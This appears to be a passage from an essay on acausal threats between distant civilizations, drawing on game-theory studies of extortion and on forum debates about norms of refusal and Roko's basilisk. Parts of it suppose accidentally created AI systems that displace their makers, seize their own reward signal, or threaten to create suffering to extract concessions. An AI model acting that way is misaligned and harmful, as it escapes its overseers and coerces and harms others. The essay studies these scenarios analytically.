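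Reputation can protect a norm of refusal in a similar way. In 2000 Martin Nowak, Karen Page and Karl Sigmund showed that fair offers can evolve in the ultimatum game if proposers can learn what responders have accepted before. Suppose proposers dividing 10 units offer 5, or 2 if they know the responder has accepted 2 before. If they know this one time in ten, a responder willing to accept 2 loses 0.3 units on average. A responder who refuses 2 avoids this loss but gets nothing when a proposer offers 2 by mistake. Refusing is still better if fewer than about 13 per cent of offers are such mistakes.

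Berger and De Silva object that models of this kind let agents learn reputations without giving anything up. In their model, a challenger can take an owner's property or respect it, and the owner can yield or fight, though fighting leaves both worse off. Challengers can give up a small part of their payoff to learn the owner's reputation first. If every owner would fight, challengers gain nothing from this information and stop acquiring it. Once they also stop taking property, the owners' readiness to fight goes untested and drifts until taking becomes profitable. In the only single state that is evolutionarily stable, challengers take property and owners yield.

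Deterrence can still persist across a range of neighbouring population states. If challengers learn only how the owner last responded, most populations evolve towards respect for property and recover from small disturbances. In one simulation of 10,000 agents, roughly 70 per cent of challengers ended up respecting property without checking the owner's last response, and about 20 per cent checked first. The challengers who check make fighting worthwhile for owners, much as selective threateners make refusal worthwhile in the threat game.

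Two of the results are discouraging for distant agents. Deterrence failed when fights did little damage, and a distant threatener may lose very little by carrying out a threat. Deterrence also failed in a run where challengers could see an owner's last 35 responses. Owners all settled on fighting just often enough to deter, so challengers stopped checking their past responses. Yielding owners and taking then became common again. The same could happen to targets that refused threats only just often enough to make them unprofitable.

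### Extortion in repeated games

William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012 that one player can extort another in a repeated prisoner's dilemma without announcing any threat. The payoffs here are the same as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 0. One extortionate strategy cooperates 60 per cent of the time after the other player has cooperated, and never after the other player has defected. Against someone who always cooperates, the extortioner averages 2.4 and the victim 0.8. If the victim cooperates less, both averages fall in proportion, so the victim does best by always cooperating, even though the extortioner always gets three times as much.

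Extortioners have trouble lasting in a population where successful strategies spread, because as they become more common they meet each other more often, and two extortioners hold each other to a payoff of 0. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, simulated extortioners alongside four well-known strategies. Extortioners were never the most common type, but they helped to break up populations of constant defectors, which let cooperative players spread. When players could adopt any strategy that remembers one round, extortion prospered only in populations of about ten or fewer, where outscoring a rival matters more than scoring well.

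*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) tested a related strategy that fixes the opponent's average payoff. With different payoffs, this strategy averaged about 2.5 against a cooperative strategy called Pavlov, which got 2, so it won every direct contest. But it got only 2 against itself, while two Pavlov players got 3 each. Pavlov drove it to extinction, both in equations and in 40 simulations with 1,024 agents.

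Forgiving strategies do better still. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, started 1,000 simulated populations of 100 players with extortion strategies, and on average they evolved towards generous ones. A generous player punishes defection only mildly and accepts a larger loss from it than the defector does. When populations could try every strategy with a one-round memory, they spent over 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as chance would predict. But generosity has a limit. In a population of 100, if an opponent's defections leave the generous player 1 unit short of the full-cooperation payoff, the opponent must end up at least about half a unit short too. Such a strategy is closer to sometimes rejecting unfair demands than to refusing every threat.

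These findings are weaker support for a norm against threats than they might seem. Extortion fails in the models largely because extortioners exploit each other, and a distant threatener can leave other threateners alone. Adami and Hintze found that coercive players who could recognize and cooperate with each other would displace constant defectors once they made up more than 20 per cent of the population. If the rivals could also recognize each other, the coercive players needed 69 per cent, and an arms race over recognition would probably follow.

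Extortion also does much better when the two sides belong to separate populations, as they may if some civilizations are much better placed to threaten than others. Hilbe and colleagues modelled hosts and the microbes living inside them. When the microbes adapted faster, the hosts evolved extortion and took more than 90 per cent of the gains from cooperation, because the microbes adjusted to the slower-changing hosts.

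Later results are mixed. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) found cycles in which extortioners help a selfish population become more compliant, and other strategies then undermine the compliant ones. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) identified "unbending" strategies against which an extortioner that maximizes its own payoff eventually offers an even split. This favors refusers, but only if the extortioner keeps playing the same opponent long enough to learn.

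Experiments with people also give mixed results. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched people with extortionate or generous opponents. Extortioners outscored every person they played but earned less than generous players, because people gave up some of their own winnings to avoid cooperating fully. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, found that extortioners earned more than generous players when people knew they were playing a computer. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, found that extortion emerges readily once players differ in power.

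### What could take the place of evolution

In all these models, players meet repeatedly, copy others who do well, or reproduce according to their payoffs, but separated civilizations don't interact in any of these ways.

How players change their strategies also affects the result. In *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations*, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) found that extortion died out when players imitated their neighbours, but could persist alongside four other strategies when players instead made short-sighted adjustments of their own. The models therefore don't show a general tendency for extortion to fail, so something else would have to sustain refusal among distant agents.

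Civilizations might reflect on their policies and derive them from principles. They could then correct accidental lapses, which would make drift less of a danger. Free riding would become a greater danger, because refusal survives in Gale and colleagues' model partly because players respond slowly to small differences in payoff. They note that players who always switched to the best available reply would give up refusing at once. Careful reasoners resemble those players, unless they take their choices as evidence about others or follow a policy chosen in advance. Threateners can reason ahead too. If they can work out that refusal would break down, they have no reason to wait for that before making threats, so the norm never succeeds, even temporarily.

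Agents that can modify themselves could prevent drift and later temptation by making their refusal permanent. But they face the free rider's choice again when deciding whether to do so, and permanence is worth having only if threateners can foresee it. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* offers some indirect support for not simply following immediate payoffs. It models selection on the rules by which players learn, and argues that purely selfish learning doesn't fully explain how people respond to extortionate opponents. An agent might likewise choose a way of learning that doesn't yield to extortion. But threateners can also make themselves rigid, and in the model of hosts and microbes, the extortioners were the ones who gained by adapting slowly.

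Growth within a single region is more promising, because the harm from a distant threat usually happens elsewhere. When the paperclip-lovers mistreat animals in their own region, a target that cares about animals loses something it values but none of its own resources. Giving in uses its resources, because it has to make paperclips. If groups that refuse grew by 10 per cent per period and groups that give in grew by 6 per cent, a region that began with equal numbers of each would be 80 per cent refusers after 38 periods.

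Threateners also grow more slowly than their competitors, because carrying out a threat uses resources at home, while the paperclips they gain appear in a region they can never reach. The same pressures would operate in many regions, so distant agents could predict the trend without observing it. This seems a better reason than any analogy with repeated games to expect agents to keep refusing threats. However, it applies only where groups within a region are still competing, and refusing no longer gives an advantage once threats stop.

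The same process also favours agents who don't care about distant events. They neither make threats nor give in to them, and they use no resources on acausal trade. Growth could therefore make threats rare mainly by leaving fewer agents who can be threatened. A civilization that secured its region early and still cared about distant animals would have faced little of this selection for refusing threats, and would remain exposed to any threateners that had also stopped competing.

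## Which agents the norm would fail to restrain or protect

Even if agents who reason carefully about each other adopted a norm of refusing threats, how often threats occurred would depend on which other agents exist, and there is very little evidence about that. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a response to Bostrom's essay on cosmic norms, argues that the idea of such norms rests on poorly grounded assumptions about how aliens and superintelligent AI systems think, and about whether aliens want to expand. It cites evolutionary biology and ecology as reasons not to take alien rationality for granted.

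### Agents with no interest in distant events

An agent that cares only about its own region has no use for distant threats, because if the target gave in, the gains would appear somewhere the agent doesn't care about. Agents that never think about distant minds don't make such threats either. The norm has no distant threats to restrain in these cases, although such agents may well extort their neighbours or mistreat animals for their own convenience. A distant civilization that cares about those animals can't threaten or bribe these agents into stopping.

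Indifferent agents also make random threats less rewarding for threateners, because they never give in. In the threat game, such threats leave the threatener worse off once more than 80 per cent of targets refuse. If half the population is indifferent, just over 60 per cent of the other half must refuse to reach that point. If more than 80 per cent is indifferent, nobody else has to refuse. But this works only while threateners can't tell who is indifferent. It may be easier to predict what a civilization values than whether it would give in, and a threatener that could predict values would threaten only the civilizations that care.

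### Agents that value others' suffering

The refusal threshold depends on the threatener losing something by carrying out a threat. An agent that enjoys others' suffering loses less, which raises the threshold. If it values that enjoyment more than the resources it uses to carry out the threat, it gains even when everyone refuses, so no share of refusers can deter it.

An agent that harms others out of cruelty isn't making threats by Schelling's definition, since it would want to do the harm anyway. Every agent could therefore obey a norm against threats while cruel agents still caused enormous suffering. A target could offer a cruel agent concessions to stop, and giving up 4 units of value to avoid losing 6 looks reasonable when refusing wouldn't deter anyone. But such concessions also reward other agents for acquiring cruel preferences, or for pretending to have them.

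Evidential cooperation doesn't clearly exclude cruel agents either. The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* describes ideal participants in this kind of cooperation as all pursuing one compromise among their values. A cruel participant's values would presumably receive some weight, though other participants' values might easily outweigh them. Its victims' values would receive weight of their own only if the victims could take part too. Otherwise, the victims would depend on participants who happened to care about them.

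### AI systems created by accident

When Wei Dai questioned Critch in 2023, he also suggested that most of the agents engaged in acausal trade could be AI systems that other civilizations created by accident. He thinks humanity runs a very high risk of building AI with goals its makers didn't intend, and he sees no reason to believe that humanity is unusual among civilizations at this stage. Dai thought this possibility made it even harder to work out how these agents would deal with each other.

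His suggestion weakens Critch's case for shared norms, which relies on what helps civilizations made up of many members and groups flourish. An AI system that displaced its makers may have no such members or groups. It could still work out that refusing threats is a good policy, because that takes foresight rather than a social history.

How worrying these systems are depends largely on what they want. One that has seized control of its own reward signal may care about nothing else, which makes it another indifferent agent. A system that wants as many paperclips as possible, everywhere, is more worrying because it would be well placed to make threats and hard to threaten in return. It has something to gain from any agent that can make paperclips, and it can create suffering to influence agents that hate suffering. Others have little to threaten it with, because a civilization that never intended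 to make paperclips has none to withhold.

One more hopeful forum writer expects accidental AI systems to want such varied things that their influence on acausal trade mostly cancels out, leaving the values that social species commonly evolve. This is plausible for trade, where one agent's wish for more of something can offset another's wish for less. But the harms from threats don't cancel out, because two systems that torment animals for different reasons cause more suffering than one.

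A reader of Critch's 2023 post expected aggressive expansionists to hold most of the resources, since other agents would drop out or lose the competition. The reader added that failed attempts to give AI systems human values might leave distorted versions of those values, possibly including bad ones. Expansionists don't necessarily make threats, and many of the largest may be indifferent to distant events, because agents grow faster if they devote no resources to them. But an expansionist that does care about distant events can carry out a threat with a tiny fraction of its resources and do far more harm than a small civilization could.

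### Civilizations too young to take part

Another reader of the post argued that the years before advanced AI are not an equilibrium whose norms all parties have thought through. The reader compared humanity to explorers wandering into a jungle. Parts of the jungle may be stable because their inhabitants keep norms among themselves, but those norms needn't protect foolish explorers. The reader also compared building AI systems that nobody can interpret to signing contracts without reading them. Critch agreed that such norms probably won't help, and said humans seem quite likely to destroy themselves with AI fairly soon.

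In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch thinks the norms probably allow civilizations time to work out what to endorse, because almost everyone would prefer norms that can be discovered in the time available. A young civilization might then avoid being treated as a violator merely for being slow. But a third reader suggested that humans may not be advanced enough to count as parties to the norms, or that their treatment of animals may already have marked them as violators whom others can treat badly.

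A young civilization would also struggle to commit itself to refusing threats. A human government that promised to refuse could lose office a few years later, so its promise would do little to deter a distant threatener that understood this.

Older civilizations might protect younger ones through a kind of insurance. In one version, civilizations that survive the arrival of advanced AI would trade with hostile AI systems elsewhere to get them to spare their makers. A participant in a discussion of the idea pointed out that present-day humans can't make their choices depend on those of aliens, and can't rescue anyone. Only humanity's successors could join, in worlds where humanity had survived. So a civilization that failed would qualify for help only because of what it would have done if it had succeeded. The insurers would also have to distinguish civilizations that had really failed from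 ones that merely seem plausible in their models, which might take an enormous amount of computation.

### Beings too weak to bargain

Some beings will never be able to reason about norms. In the 2026 discussion of Critch's essay on shared morality, a reader wondered whether respect for boundaries extends to grass. The reader could see why agents of roughly similar power would coordinate, especially if they could communicate or respond to each other's strategies, but was less sure why norms would stop the very powerful from crushing the very weak. The reader suspected that an agent must be able to model other participants to count as a participant itself.

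Critch agreed that the norm protects grass less than it protects humans, but objected to rounding small values down to zero, because they add up at large scales. If a field of grass mattered a millionth as much as a person, destroying a trillion fields would be as bad as killing a million people. The reader found this reasonably compelling. The argument seems right about value, but it gives grass little protection in practice, since almost any use for the land would outweigh a millionth of a person.

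Another critic claimed that the focal answer would permit the powerful to exploit sentient beings with no effective power. Critch speculated that it would not, because most beings would want insurance against becoming powerless and would therefore favour a norm of mercy. But he set aside beings that no powerful agent is willing to defend, and the critic replied that there may be a great many of those. Critch was less confident of the norm of mercy than of the norm against stealing, and he didn't claim to know how many agents follow it.

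An agent wants such insurance more when it faces greater risk. If showing mercy takes 1 unit from a civilization, and receiving mercy when powerless would save it 1,000 units, the norm is worth having when the civilization's chance of becoming powerless is above one in a thousand. A civilization that controls a region no rival can reach might put that chance far lower.

One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum expected agents to be less interested in cooperating the more powerful they were. The powerless would cooperate gladly to avoid being crushed, while an all-powerful being that knew it had no equal would probably have no interest in it. Real agents are unsure of their rank, and some might punish wrongs out of pride or honour even when doing so hurt them. The reader doubted that this would fully make up for differences in power, and concluded that the norms of powerful beings should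 count for more, though slightly less than in proportion to their power. Bostrom guesses that one cosmic norm may be that people should avoid harming things the cosmic host is likely to care about, which would protect the weak only as far as the powerful care about them.

Weak beings are also the most likely victims of distant threats. When the paperclip-lovers mistreat animals to influence a civilization elsewhere, the animals are hostages and cannot deter anyone by adopting a policy of their own. The animals suffer if that civilization refuses to give in, so a norm of refusal helps them only by making threats less common.

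### Why humans make poor targets

An agent that knows too little to take part in the norm is at least hard to extort. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a post for people distressed by the subject, argues that acausal threats don't work on humans. Many of these people fear Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes those who knew it might exist but didn't help create it.

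In a 2014 statement quoted in the post, Yudkowsky says that punishing people after the fact would use resources and gain the AI nothing. He accepts that some decision theories leave room to dispute this, but adds that the AI would prefer people to believe in the punishment without having to inflict it. A person would need to know a great deal about how the AI decides to be confident that it wasn't bluffing. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth knew enough to become a target, even by trying. The post adds that modelling an AI closely enough to make a specific deal with it would take a brain vastly larger than a human's, perhaps the size of a planet.

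A general argument about possible AI systems leaves a person with the same beliefs whether or not a particular AI would carry out its threat, so the AI gains nothing by being the kind that would. This holds even if Critch is right that agents can reason about each other without computationally intensive simulations, and even if a short argument can convey a threat as well as support a norm. One commenter asked whether punishment might still be worthwhile if it made people only slightly more likely to cooperate, but it can't make even a slight difference to people whose beliefs don't depend on whether it will happen.

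Another commenter worried that the argument would no longer apply once advanced AI exists, since AI systems might understand distant minds well enough to become targets themselves. The argument also covers only threats made to humans, not threats to harm humans made to someone else. The post compares humanity to a child in a room full of adults, some friendly and others not. Few people would try to extort money from a small child, but a kidnapper might take the child to extort money from its parents.

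### What "rare" measures

Suppose there are 1,000 threateners. Of these, 990 each control one star system and do 6 units of harm. The other ten each control 20 star systems and do 600 units of harm. A norm then stops all 990 and none of the ten.

| Measure | Before the norm | After the norm | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of threateners | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Star systems they control | 1,190 | 200 | 17% |
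| Units of harm they do | 11,940 | 6,000 | 50% |

The norm has almost abolished threats by the first measure, yet half of the harm continues. The numbers are invented, but there are reasons to expect a pattern like this. Cruel agents are hard to deter and eager to do harm, and large expansionists can do great harm at little loss to themselves. Targets also find extreme threats the hardest to refuse.

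Total harm can also be misleading. If every target gave in, threateners would never have to carry out a threat, so the harm would be zero even though extortion was everywhere. Adding up what targets hand over would count the extortion, but not the animals that suffer when targets refuse.

In another online discussion, one participant thought it unlikely that extortion takes more than 5 per cent of usable resources, weighted by how much the participant cared about them. They guessed that additional gains from trade were worth more, perhaps 10 per cent of the value of our universe, but were "wildly uncertain" about both figures. Even if the first guess is right, a threatener could cause a great deal of suffering with a very small share of the resources.

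In an infinite universe, the share of agents who make threats may not have a single correct value. If infinitely many agents make threats and infinitely many don't, the share depends on the order in which one counts them, or on how much weight one gives each region. Two civilizations could therefore agree about every individual threat and still disagree about whether threats are rare.
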